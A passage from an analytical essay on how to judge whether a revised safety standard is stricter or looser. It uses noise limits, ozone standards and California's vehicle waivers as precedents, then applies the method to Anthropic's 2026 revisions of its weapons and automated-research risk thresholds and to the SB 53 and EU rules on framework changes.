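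Developers can therefore choose their own classes, and a developer that later changes the limits between them can change a risk's rating without changing its estimate of the risk. To check a revision, outsiders would need the numerical limits and colours from both versions. They could then place the same attacks on both grids, just as rating a $3 million loss under versions D and E of the military standard shows what changed between them.

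## How have regulators ranked standards that moved both ways?

Long before AI risk thresholds existed, regulators of noise, air pollution and car exhaust replaced standards with versions that were tighter in one respect and looser in another. Each time, someone had to decide whether the new version protected people as well as the old one.

### Noise limits and exchange rates

A workplace noise limit combines a sound level with the time a worker may spend at that level each day. Regulators measure the level in dBA, decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches. The limit has a published exchange rate, the number of extra decibels that halves the permitted time. With a risk matrix, readers have to work out the exchange rate themselves from the widths of the classes.

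The US Navy changed both numbers in its noise exposure limit. *Underwater and Dive Station Work-Site Noise Surveys* (Wolgemuth, Cudahy and Schwaller, March 2008) describes the old rule, which allowed 84 dBA for eight hours and halved the allowed time for every additional 4 dB. By September 2008, the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Navy Medical Department Hearing Conservation Program Procedures* allowed 85 dBA for eight hours and halved the time for every additional 3 dB. The higher starting level loosened the limit, while the faster halving tightened it for loud noise.

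At a level of L dBA, the old rule allowed 8 / 2^((L − 84)/4) hours a day and the new one allows 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3). The two limits are equal at 88 dBA.

| Level | Old rule (84 dBA, 4 dB) | New rule (85 dBA, 3 dB) | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 dBA | 8 hours | 10.1 hours | Old |
| 85 dBA | 6.7 hours | 8 hours | Old |
| 88 dBA | 4 hours | 4 hours | Neither |
| 94 dBA | 85 minutes | 60 minutes | New |
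| 100 dBA | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | New |

Two of the tools that Wolgemuth and colleagues measured fall on opposite sides of 88 dBA. In 2002, divers recovering the gun turret of the USS Monitor, an American Civil War warship, used one of them, a high-pressure water jet, to cut through its armour. The noise inside a diver's helmet was 98 dBA, which the old rule allowed for 42.5 minutes a day and the new rule would allow for about 24. The divers worked in five-minute bursts totalling 25 minutes, which was about 59% of the old daily limit but would have slightly exceeded the new one.

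At the wreck of the USS Arizona in Pearl Harbor, a drill press produced 86.8 dBA inside a diver's helmet. The old rule allowed 295 minutes of exposure at that level and the new one would allow about 317, so a diver who drilled for 300 minutes would have broken only the old rule. Each rule prohibits some working days that the other permits, so they are incomparable under the definition used for AI thresholds.

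The Navy's loosening is smaller than it looks in the table, because the manual still uses the old 84 dBA figure in one definition. The manual puts people in the hearing programme if they are "routinely" exposed to hazardous noise, and its rule of thumb for "routinely" is a daily average above 84 dBA on more than two days in any month. Anyone who compared only the main figures would miss this.

### What the exchange rate can and can't settle

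The Department of Defense's *DoD Hearing Conservation Program* (1991) let each military service choose an exchange rate below 5 dB and called such rates "more stringent criteria". Lower rates are stricter for most workers as long as the eight-hour level stays the same. If that level is 85 dBA, a worker may spend two hours at 95 dBA with a 5 dB exchange rate but only 48 minutes with a 3 dB one.

Below 85 dBA, the 3 dB exchange rate is more lenient than the 5 dB rate, because the permitted time grows faster as the noise gets quieter. A sailor who works and sleeps on a ship may be exposed to 80 dBA around the clock. That is 150% of the daily limit with a 5 dB rate but 94% with a 3 dB rate, so the "more stringent" rule would permit it. Such exposure is rare among factory workers, but many sailors experience it.

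The 3 dB rate has a physical basis. An increase of 3 dB doubles the energy of a sound, so halving the exposure time keeps the total energy the same. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace hazards and recommends limits, concluded in 1998 that scientific evidence supported this rate. It also estimated that 8% of workers exposed to 85 dBA throughout a 40-year career would lose hearing because of the noise. No single rate fits every pattern of noise. The 5 dB rate is based on the assumption that noise at work comes with breaks in which ears can recover, but it does not require employers to provide them.

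Even if everyone accepts that equal energy does equal damage, the Navy's change is still mixed. The old rule allowed half an hour at 100 dBA, which delivers as much energy as eight hours at 88 dBA, about twice what the new rule permits. But the old rule limited eight-hour exposures to 84 dBA, which delivers about a fifth less energy than the 85 dBA allowed by the new rule. With an agreed exchange rate, regulators can calculate how much protection each group of workers gained or lost. To decide whether the Navy as a whole became better protected, they also need to know how many people work at each level.

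Two limits that cross can still be ranked if no one can reach the range where their order reverses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most private employers in the US, allows 90 dBA for eight hours and uses a 5 dB exchange rate. Its rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, requires employers to protect workers when noise exceeds the limits in a table. NIOSH recommends a limit of 85 dBA for eight hours, with a 3 dB rate. These limits cross too, at 77.5 dBA, where both would allow about 45 hours a day. OSHA's limit is stricter only below that level, where exposure would have to last even longer to exceed it. Since a day has only 24 hours, NIOSH's limit is stricter for every worker. At 100 dBA, NIOSH allows 15 minutes and OSHA allows two hours. This is the same kind of argument as ruling out M1 because nobody could build it, except that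 the length of a day is not in dispute.

The Department of Defense's *Hearing Conservation Program (HCP)* (2010) required all the services to use the 3 dB rate. It also kept a 1991 rule that safety staff must calculate a worker's exposure without counting ear protection, so better earplugs can't take anyone out of the programme. Testing an AI model without its safeguards follows the same principle, since otherwise a developer could conclude that a dangerous model doesn't need safeguards because it already has them.

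### The ozone standard of 1997

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a national limit on ground-level ozone, which irritates the lungs and can trigger asthma attacks. States whose air exceeds the limit must adopt controls on sources such as factories and traffic. From 1979 the limit was 0.12 parts per million (ppm), averaged over one hour. In July 1997 EPA replaced it with 0.08 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

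The lower concentration made the standard tighter, but the longer averaging time made it looser, because an hour of very bad air counts for less when averaged with seven better ones. EPA also changed how it counted bad days. The old standard allowed an area to exceed the limit on no more than one day a year, averaged over three years. Under the new one, officials average each year's fourth-highest daily reading over three years, so an area can have three very bad days every year and still comply.

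Two invented cities show how the standards can disagree. Each has the same pattern every year and clean air on all other days.

| City | Bad days | Highest one-hour average | Highest eight-hour average | 1979 standard | 1997 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five days a year with one hour at 0.14 ppm and seven at 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 | Fails | Meets it |
| B | Ten days a year with eight hours at 0.10 ppm | 0.10 | 0.10 | Meets it | Fails |

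Rounding also affects how strict a standard is. EPA's 1997 standard was 0.08 ppm, with readings rounded to two decimal places, so an area at 0.084 ppm met it. In 2008, EPA tightened the standard to 0.075 ppm and ended that allowance by writing the limit to three decimal places.

EPA compared the two standards by their effects on health, because it had no formula like the Navy's for converting one into the other. Studies had found that people who exercised for six to eight hours could suffer reduced lung function at concentrations well below 0.12 ppm. The agency modelled how often children playing outdoors in nine cities would breathe harmful amounts under each possible standard. It judged that an eight-hour limit of about 0.09 ppm would give roughly the same protection as the old standard, so a limit of 0.08 ppm would give more.

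That equivalence is an average over many places and people. It's a good reason to think the new standard protected the country better, but it doesn't show that residents of a place like City A were better protected. EPA's scientific advisers also told the agency that no clear line separated the levels it was considering, and that choosing among them was a policy decision. The studies could rule out some options, but officials still had to decide how much risk to accept.

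The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set a standard that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, but EPA doesn't have to show that a new standard is stricter than the old one. EPA could find that even a strict standard is insufficient and tighten it, and in principle it could relax a standard that was more protective than necessary. The Act has different rules for controls that states have already adopted.

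### The rule against backsliding

Under the anti-backsliding rule in section 172(e) of the Clean Air Act, if EPA relaxes a health standard, areas that haven't yet met the old one must have controls at least as stringent as before. It was unclear whether this rule applied when EPA withdrew the one-hour ozone standard, because the section mentions only relaxing a standard and the agency believed it had strengthened this one.

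EPA decided to follow the principle anyway. It reasoned that if Congress wanted to preserve controls when a standard became weaker, Congress would hardly have wanted them to lapse when a standard became stronger. But EPA's 2004 rules for the changeover kept only some of the old controls. The Los Angeles region's air quality agency, several states and environmental groups argued that EPA had dropped too many, while industry groups argued that it had kept too many.

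A federal appeals court decided the case, *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA*, in December 2006. It allowed EPA to withdraw the one-hour standard but held that the agency had to keep more of its protections. These included stricter permits for new factories in badly polluted areas, fees for polluters in areas that missed their deadlines, and backup measures for areas that fell behind. EPA couldn't drop them on the ground that the new standard was better for health overall.

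The ruling separated the choice of a new standard from the question of whether to keep existing controls, which people tend to merge when they argue about a mixed change. EPA could rely on its scientific judgment to choose the standard, but areas with dirty air kept their existing controls whether or not that judgment was right, so nobody had to decide whether one hour at 0.14 ppm was worse than eight hours at 0.10 ppm.

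An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by keeping safeguards on any model that met an earlier threshold, even if it doesn't meet the revised one. If M1 already existed when the developer replaced the expert clause with a novice clause, it would keep its safeguards. But the Clean Air Act's rule covers only areas that had failed the old standard by the time it changed. A similar rule for AI wouldn't cover a model like M1 built a year after the revision, which is usually the greater worry. Keeping the old clause and joining the new one to it with "or" would cover both cases, but it would also restrict more models.

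### California's cars

Federal law generally prevents American states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California is the exception, because it was regulating car exhaust before Congress did. It can ask EPA to waive the ban, and section 209(b) of the Clean Air Act specifies how its standards must compare with the federal ones.

Before 1977, California's emission standard for each pollutant had to be more stringent than the federal one. Carmakers found it hard to reduce nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide together, since some engine changes that reduced one made the other harder to control. Nitrogen oxides help to form smog, which was California's worst air problem. The state wanted a tighter limit on nitrogen oxides and was willing to accept a looser one on carbon monoxide, but the rule did not allow this.

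Congress therefore changed the test in 1977. California now has to determine that its standards will be, "in the aggregate, at least as protective of public health and welfare" as the federal ones. A mixed set of standards can pass, so California can give up some protection against one pollutant to get more against another.

The Act kept the old standard-by-standard comparison as a shortcut. If every California standard is at least as stringent as its federal counterpart, the state's standards count as protective enough, and nobody has to weigh one pollutant against another. In the terms used for AI thresholds, regulators rely on the product order when it can rank the two sets of standards, and otherwise judge overall protection.

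Congress didn't say how much carbon monoxide offsets a given amount of nitrogen oxides. It chose who would decide instead. California makes the determination, and EPA can reject it only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", a legal standard that a reasoned decision with some evidence behind it will usually meet. (EPA can also refuse a waiver if California doesn't need its own standards to deal with compelling and extraordinary conditions, or if carmakers wouldn't have enough time to develop the technology.)

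In *Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1979), a federal appeals court held that EPA should presume California's determination to be sound, and that opponents bear the burden of proving otherwise. California's determination therefore stands when the evidence on a trade-off is evenly balanced.

Carmakers tested this in 2009, when EPA was considering a waiver for California's limits on greenhouse gases from cars. They argued that the limits would make new cars more expensive, so drivers would keep older, dirtier cars longer and smog would get worse. EPA concluded that they hadn't proved this and granted the waiver. Developers might likewise respond to a new threshold by building different models, but under this test somebody has to produce evidence that they would.

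In May 2025 Congress passed resolutions to cancel several of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to phase out new petrol cars, and President Trump signed them in June. The resolutions did not change the wording of the aggregate test.

Giving AI developers the same benefit of the doubt would be risky. California holds public hearings before it adopts a standard, EPA then reviews the result, and the state's own residents breathe the pollution if it misjudges the trade-off. A developer that misjudges a mixed change saves money on safeguards, while most of the harm would fall on other people. This is a reason to make the developer prove that its new threshold protects people at least as well as the old one or, failing that, to have someone else review its reasoning.

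### What AI rules require when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 has no test of whether a new version of a threshold is stricter, laxer or equally protective. A developer may loosen a threshold without approval if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days, so it could be using the new threshold for weeks before outsiders see it. Loosening a threshold also reduces the developer's legal obligations, because SB 53 makes the developer's own framework binding. A company that would have broken its old framework by releasing a model without safeguards may be able to comply by revising the framework first.

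SB 53 doesn't define "material" either, so the developer is the first to judge whether it must publish a justification. That leaves room for disagreement about revisions like Anthropic's "mostly clarificatory" one of April 2026. A developer that treated a loosening as a clarification might publish the new text without explaining why the threshold should cover fewer models.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that knowingly described a plain loosening as a strengthening could face that penalty. If the change was mixed, it would be much harder to show that "stricter" was false, because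 the company could point to the part it had tightened.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to include a changelog with every update of their framework, even if they consider the change immaterial. The changelog describes how and why the framework changed. Developers also agree to give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it, and to assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it.

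The code also says that a framework should be at least state of the art. This minimum doesn't depend on the previous version, so a developer whose thresholds were well above the minimum could loosen them and still comply. A developer that tightened a poor framework might still be below it. The AI Office can object to a framework that falls short, but it doesn't have to decide whether a revision made the framework stricter or looser overall.

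| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes need an explanation | Material modifications | Every update |
| Who receives the new version | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |
| Minimum standard for the new version | None for how strict its thresholds are | At least state of the art |
| Comparison with the old version | A justification, with no test of strictness | A changelog, with no test of strictness |

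The code does have a relative test for models, which lets a developer do less evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the old one on any relevant benchmark. This is close to a product order, in which a clear increase in one dangerous ability can't be offset by a decrease in another. A similar test for frameworks would let a developer make changes that only tighten a framework without further argument, but require a fuller case for changes that tighten some parts and loosen others.

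For now, outsiders have to check the explanations against the text. Anthropic's redlines make that easier, but a redline of the Navy's noise rule would show only 84 becoming 85 and 4 becoming 3. Someone still had to work through the cases to find out that the drill operator gained 22 minutes of allowed exposure a day and the diver with the water jet lost almost 19.

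## Did Anthropic's May 2026 revision tighten or loosen its threshold for novel weapons?

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The non-novel threshold covers models that help people with basic technical training make existing kinds of weapons. The novel threshold covers models that help more capable attackers develop new kinds. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the novel threshold. A model now has to give more help to meet it, which loosens the threshold, but the weapon doesn't have to be as destructive, which tightens it. The wording alone therefore can't show whether the threshold became stricter or looser overall. What is known about actual models suggests it loosened, though not conclusively.

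### The old and new wording

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) with the wording that replaced it in May.

| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Since version 3.3 | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier | Laxer |
| Task | "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | Laxer |
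| Actor | "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Severity | Damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | Stricter |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Depends on how Anthropic read the old text |

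The new wording is quoted from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. Its changelog lists no change to this threshold after the May revision, version 3.3, so the four footnotes that define the team, the harm, the baseline and the number of specialists evidently date from May too. A fifth footnote, about "three model generations", belongs to the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic revised in July.

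### What a model now has to do

The old wording set an uplift condition, because "significantly help" compares an attacker's prospects with and without the model. The new wording is closer to an absolute condition, which a model meets if a team could use it to complete work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

Suppose a model halves a team's development time and catches many of its mistakes, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist. The model meets the old test of capability, because it helps significantly, but not the new one. Any model that meets the new test also meets the old one, because a model that can replace such a specialist significantly helps any team that lacks one. If the actor and the severity stay fixed, this part of the revision therefore loosens the threshold.

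In a footnote, Anthropic gives hundreds as an example of "a small number". A model that could replace an expert whose skills thousands of people share might therefore not meet the threshold, however much it helped. The new wording also leaves out help with obtaining a weapon, which the old wording included.

"End-to-end" is less demanding than it sounds, because it describes what the team can do with the model, not what the model can do alone. If the team can do most of the work without the model, a model that supplies the missing expertise at one difficult stage could be enough to meet the threshold.

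### The actor, the severity and the baseline

It is harder to tell whether the threshold tightened or loosened on the actor axis. More money makes a team more able, and naming a more able actor makes an absolute condition stricter. But the new team lacks the specialist whom the model replaces, while the old "expert-backed" team might have had one. A government, for example, might already employ one of the few hundred such specialists. A model that made that government's team much more likely to succeed would have given significant help under the old wording, but it would not replace anyone the team needed to recruit.

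The two descriptions could even refer to much the same team. Anthropic put no figure on "moderately resourced", and its example of a well-resourced team had millions of dollars, which would be modest for a state weapons programme. Anthropic described a similar threshold in its March 2025 policy as covering substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", which suggests a larger organisation than either later version does.

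The severity part more clearly became stricter, because the minimum harm fell from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. The old wording was an uplift condition, but a team with no specialist and no AI presumably has almost no chance of causing a disaster on that scale, so it works like an absolute condition here. Nobody can say how much stricter this part became, because "far beyond" could mean three times as bad or a hundred times, and estimates of COVID-19 deaths differ widely.

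Because the baseline is fixed at 2023, a model that can replace the specialist still counts even if rival models already can. The fixed year makes the threshold stricter if Anthropic previously used a baseline that moved as AI improved, and slightly laxer if it previously compared models with a world without AI.

However, the footnote fits awkwardly with the main text, which refers to expertise that is "currently" the primary barrier. If AI tools removed that barrier, a developer could argue that models were no longer replacing anything scarce. The 2023 baseline is a good reply to that argument, but Anthropic gives the year only as an example.

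### A model that only one version catches

We can use two hypothetical models to test whether either trigger set contains the other. Both cases involve the same well-resourced team, so differences between actors don't affect the comparison. All the numbers are invented.

Without AI or a world-leading specialist, the team has a 1% chance of causing harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and practically no chance of causing harm far beyond that scale. With a specialist, the chance of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse would be 20%. In this example, "significantly help" means adding at least five percentage points, and "functionally substitute" means bringing the team to at least 20% without the specialist.

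| | Chance of harm comparable with COVID-19 or worse | Chance of harm far beyond COVID-19 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 6% | Catches it | Misses it |
| Model Y | 25% | 1% | Misses it | Catches it |

Model X is a useful assistant but can't replace the specialist, and some of its help extends to the worst weapons. Model Y can replace the specialist, but only for weapons roughly as destructive as COVID-19. If both models are possible, the two versions of the threshold can't be ranked by strictness.

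Models X and Y may not be equally plausible. A model that could replace a world-leading specialist would probably also give significant help with worse weapons, since significant help is a fairly low bar. If that were always true, Model Y couldn't exist, and the new threshold would be laxer across all real models. Model X is more plausible, because a model that improves gradually is likely to become a good assistant to experts before it can replace one. Model Y would be more plausible if weapons far worse than COVID-19 face obstacles that no adviser could remove.

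### Was Mythos 5 a real Model X?

The question matters in practice for one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the non-novel threshold, CB-1. It judged that the model had not crossed the novel threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

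That is close to the old wording, under which a model had to "significantly help threat actors". But Anthropic doesn't specify there how destructive a weapon the model could help with. If the help extended to novel weapons far worse than COVID-19, Mythos 5, like Model X, would have met the old threshold but not the new one. If it extended only to lesser weapons, Mythos 5 would have met neither. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing whether Mythos 5 met the threshold as worded in version 3.1.

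According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds, although it had concluded that the model met only one. The verdict therefore affected the safeguards less than it might have. Anthropic had done something similar in 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them.

Gentic.news argues that the gap between what tests can measure and what the threshold describes biases verdicts towards "not crossed". It recommends intermediate warning levels to shift the bias towards caution. The old wording provided something like an intermediate level, since a model could meet it by helping experts without replacing them. Anthropic's voluntary precautions for Mythos 5 provided some of the same protection, but the company can withdraw them without revising its policy.

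Applying a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it covers every use. In August, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not covered the contractor chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. No wording of the threshold for novel weapons would have prevented that.

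### Anthropic's reasons and an objection to them

The new threshold makes explicit the threat model that Anthropic said it wanted to track better. The company treats scarce expertise as the main barrier to novel weapons, so the critical point is when a model removes that barrier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both this threshold and the one for automated research as updated.

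If the theory is right, there is a good case for the narrower wording, because a model that speeds up the easier work adds little danger while the team still lacks the specialist. A threshold that covers such a model could lead the developer to restrict legitimate research for little benefit.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable primary scenario, but he worries that the revised threshold considers only that scenario. The worry applies most to teams that already have a specialist. Their main obstacle must be something else, and a model might remove it without replacing an expert.

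Mowshowitz accepts that developers may sometimes loosen a threshold, because otherwise nobody could risk writing a strict one. But Mowshowitz thinks the bar for changing the rules should be much higher than it is now, especially when a particular model is about to test them. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act as if an obviously risky model had crossed it even when it technically hadn't. The extra protections for Mythos 5 fit the second prediction. The May revision would fit the first if Anthropic expected one of its models to meet the old wording, but the timing alone can't show that.

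### What re-testing past models can show

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, two days after the revision. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of a passage in that model's system card, the company called the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision. If it was only a clarification, the arguments Anthropic had already made about earlier models should still hold under the new wording.

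A developer can check whether a revision tightened or loosened a threshold by judging its past models again under the new version. In this case, the results appear consistent with a clarification. Anthropic said the verdict on Mythos 5 was less clear than those on previous models, which implies that the earlier models were further from crossing the threshold. No past model seems to have crossed it because of the revision.

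This is evidence about one half of the change. An existing model could have met the threshold under the lower severity floor if it could already replace a specialist for weapons comparable with COVID-19. None did, so Anthropic has no known model like Model Y.

But the same exercise can't reveal a loosening if no past model met the old threshold. Suppose a city raises a speed limit from 50 to 60 kilometres an hour and then checks the change against cars that were all driving at 40. None of them was speeding under either limit, so the check can't show that the new limit is looser.

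Only models near the boundary matter here, and most of them don't exist yet. Re-testing Mythos 5 would therefore be more useful than re-testing a dozen weaker models. Even if both versions of the threshold gave the same result for Mythos 5, they could still give different results for its successors, which might help expert teams much more and still fall short of replacing a specialist.

The tests add further uncertainty. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the novel threshold, and pointed out that the company depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated evaluation for the threshold that MCNAIR knew of had appeared in the Opus 4.8 system card in May. If companies release models faster than they can run the labor-intensive evaluations, they may have to rely on tests designed for weaker models.

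MCNAIR also describes Anthropic's assessment as focusing on whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate" expert researchers. A model that accelerates researchers without substituting for them could have met the old wording but doesn't meet the new one. If evaluators still measure acceleration, Anthropic may already have much of the evidence needed to apply both versions.

### What an expected-harm comparison would need

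Comparing residual harm under the two versions requires estimating how likely models like X and Y are and how much harm each would lead to. To illustrate the calculation with the earlier percentages, suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack comparable with COVID-19 kills 10 million people and one far beyond it kills 100 million.

With Model X, a team has a 4% chance of killing 10 million people and a 6% chance of killing 100 million, or 6.4 million expected deaths per attempt. With Model Y, the chances are 24% and 1%, or 3.4 million expected deaths. With neither model, the team has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. Model X therefore adds 6.3 million expected deaths per attempt, and Model Y adds 3.3 million.

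On these figures, the new version leaves less residual harm only if Model Y is at least 1.9 times as likely as Model X. The number of attempts a year, one of the most disputed inputs, doesn't affect the result because both models help the same kind of team. The result still depends on how likely each model is and how large the attacks would be.

The comparison also depends on whether Model X meets the non-novel threshold. If it also helps novices enough to do so, it gets ASL-3 protections anyway. Meeting the novel threshold would then only widen coverage, since Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more potential uses. Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to them.

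Suppose ASL-3 prevents 80% of the harm from a model and the wider protections prevent 90%. Missing Model X then adds 630,000 expected deaths per attempt instead of several million. If Model Y doesn't meet the non-novel threshold, catching it prevents about 3 million. The new version would then do better even if Y were only about a quarter as likely as X. If both models meet the non-novel threshold, the break-even ratio stays at 1.9.

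The worst case for the revision is a specialised tool like M1, which helps experts a lot but barely helps novices. It could meet neither threshold and so get neither set of protections.

Outsiders can see only part of what a real calculation would require.

| Quantity | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of model developers are likely to build | Released models and a few descriptions of unreleased ones |
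| How many well-resourced teams might try | Forecasts of human-caused epidemics in general, which don't isolate these teams |
| How much a model raises their chance of success | Anthropic's verdicts and some of its test results |
| How many people the weapons could kill | A comparison with COVID-19 |
| How much the wider protections add to ASL-3 | A general description of the protections |

Anthropic's policy lets it redact its Risk Reports for public safety, among other reasons, and some of this information could help an attacker. Outside reviewers can see more than the public does. The evaluation group METR assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, using five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with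 similar access to the biological evidence could judge Mythos 5 under both versions of the threshold without publishing the details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not requested one of the August report.

### What a likelihood–severity grid would show

The May revision could look like no change on the invented tenfold grid used earlier. Suppose there is one attempt every 100 years. The mildest risk that meets the old wording, with its five-point gain, is then 0.0005 attacks a year, each killing 100 million people. The mildest risk that meets the new wording is 0.002 attacks a year, each killing 10 million.

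If we add two columns to the grid for these larger death tolls, the threshold moves one row up and one column to the left. Both positions are red and lie on the same diagonal, so the revision would count as neutral. The grid would correctly show that Anthropic had raised the threshold's likelihood and lowered its severity. But it wouldn't show that the mildest risk covered now has 20,000 expected deaths a year, down from 50,000.

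That fall makes the threshold look stricter, but the calculation with Models X and Y favoured the old wording unless Y was nearly twice as likely as X. The two results differ because a point on a grid shows the edge of a threshold, not the models beyond it. The grid also leaves out the specialist and the 2023 baseline. A coarser grid, such as the US military's, would hide even the change in severity.

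### The automated-research threshold is easier to rank

The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's automated-research threshold can be ranked as stricter or looser without any estimates, though it looks more technical than the May revision. The threshold can be met in two ways. The first, which Anthropic left unchanged, is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that probably results from automation, and Anthropic changed two of the requirements for this one.

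| Requirement | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Double the rate expected without significant contributions from AI | Double that rate, and also double the fastest extended rate observed without such contributions |
| Further acceleration | The trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" | The trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

"Extended" means over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

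Both changes make the threshold harder to meet. A pace that is double both rates is also double the first, and anything that seems likely to happen could happen. Every situation that meets the new wording therefore also meets the old one, so there is no need to weigh a tightening against a loosening.

The old wording also covers some cases that the new one doesn't, so the new version is laxer there. In an example with invented rates, Anthropic would expect one unit of progress a year without AI, the fastest extended rate it has observed is 1.5, and the current rate is 2.2 and rising because of automation. Under version 3.1 the rate has to reach 2, so the threshold is met. Under version 3.4 it also has to reach 3, so the threshold isn't met.

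Anthropic's explanation concerns only a constant or slowing pace. Other factors might continue to offset AI's contribution, so there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue without accelerating. Anthropic also said that the runaway self-improvement it wanted to capture had been hard to define.

Anthropic can reasonably call the change a clarification for a constant or slowing pace, because version 3.1 already required that the trend could lead to greater acceleration. But the revision also excludes the pace in the example, which is rising. One advantage of the new comparison is that Anthropic can measure how fast AI progressed in the past, while nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without help from AI.

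The April revision had already resolved another ambiguity by choosing the less strict meaning. In February, Anthropic had described the required acceleration as compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic explained that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 adopted the first meaning. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, so anyone who had read the February text the second way would see the threshold as less strict after April, and even less strict after July.

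These revisions affect more than one set of safeguards because Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold. The company must obtain an external review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers such a model, and its conditional promises to delay development also depend on the term. A narrower threshold makes these commitments apply in fewer cases.

The July change may not have altered any verdict so far. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the August Risk Report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be. That suggests progress hadn't doubled under either wording. After Anthropic stated in November that it had met the threshold, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*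 (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, had criticized the company over the race to build AI that can build itself, not over where Anthropic had set the threshold.
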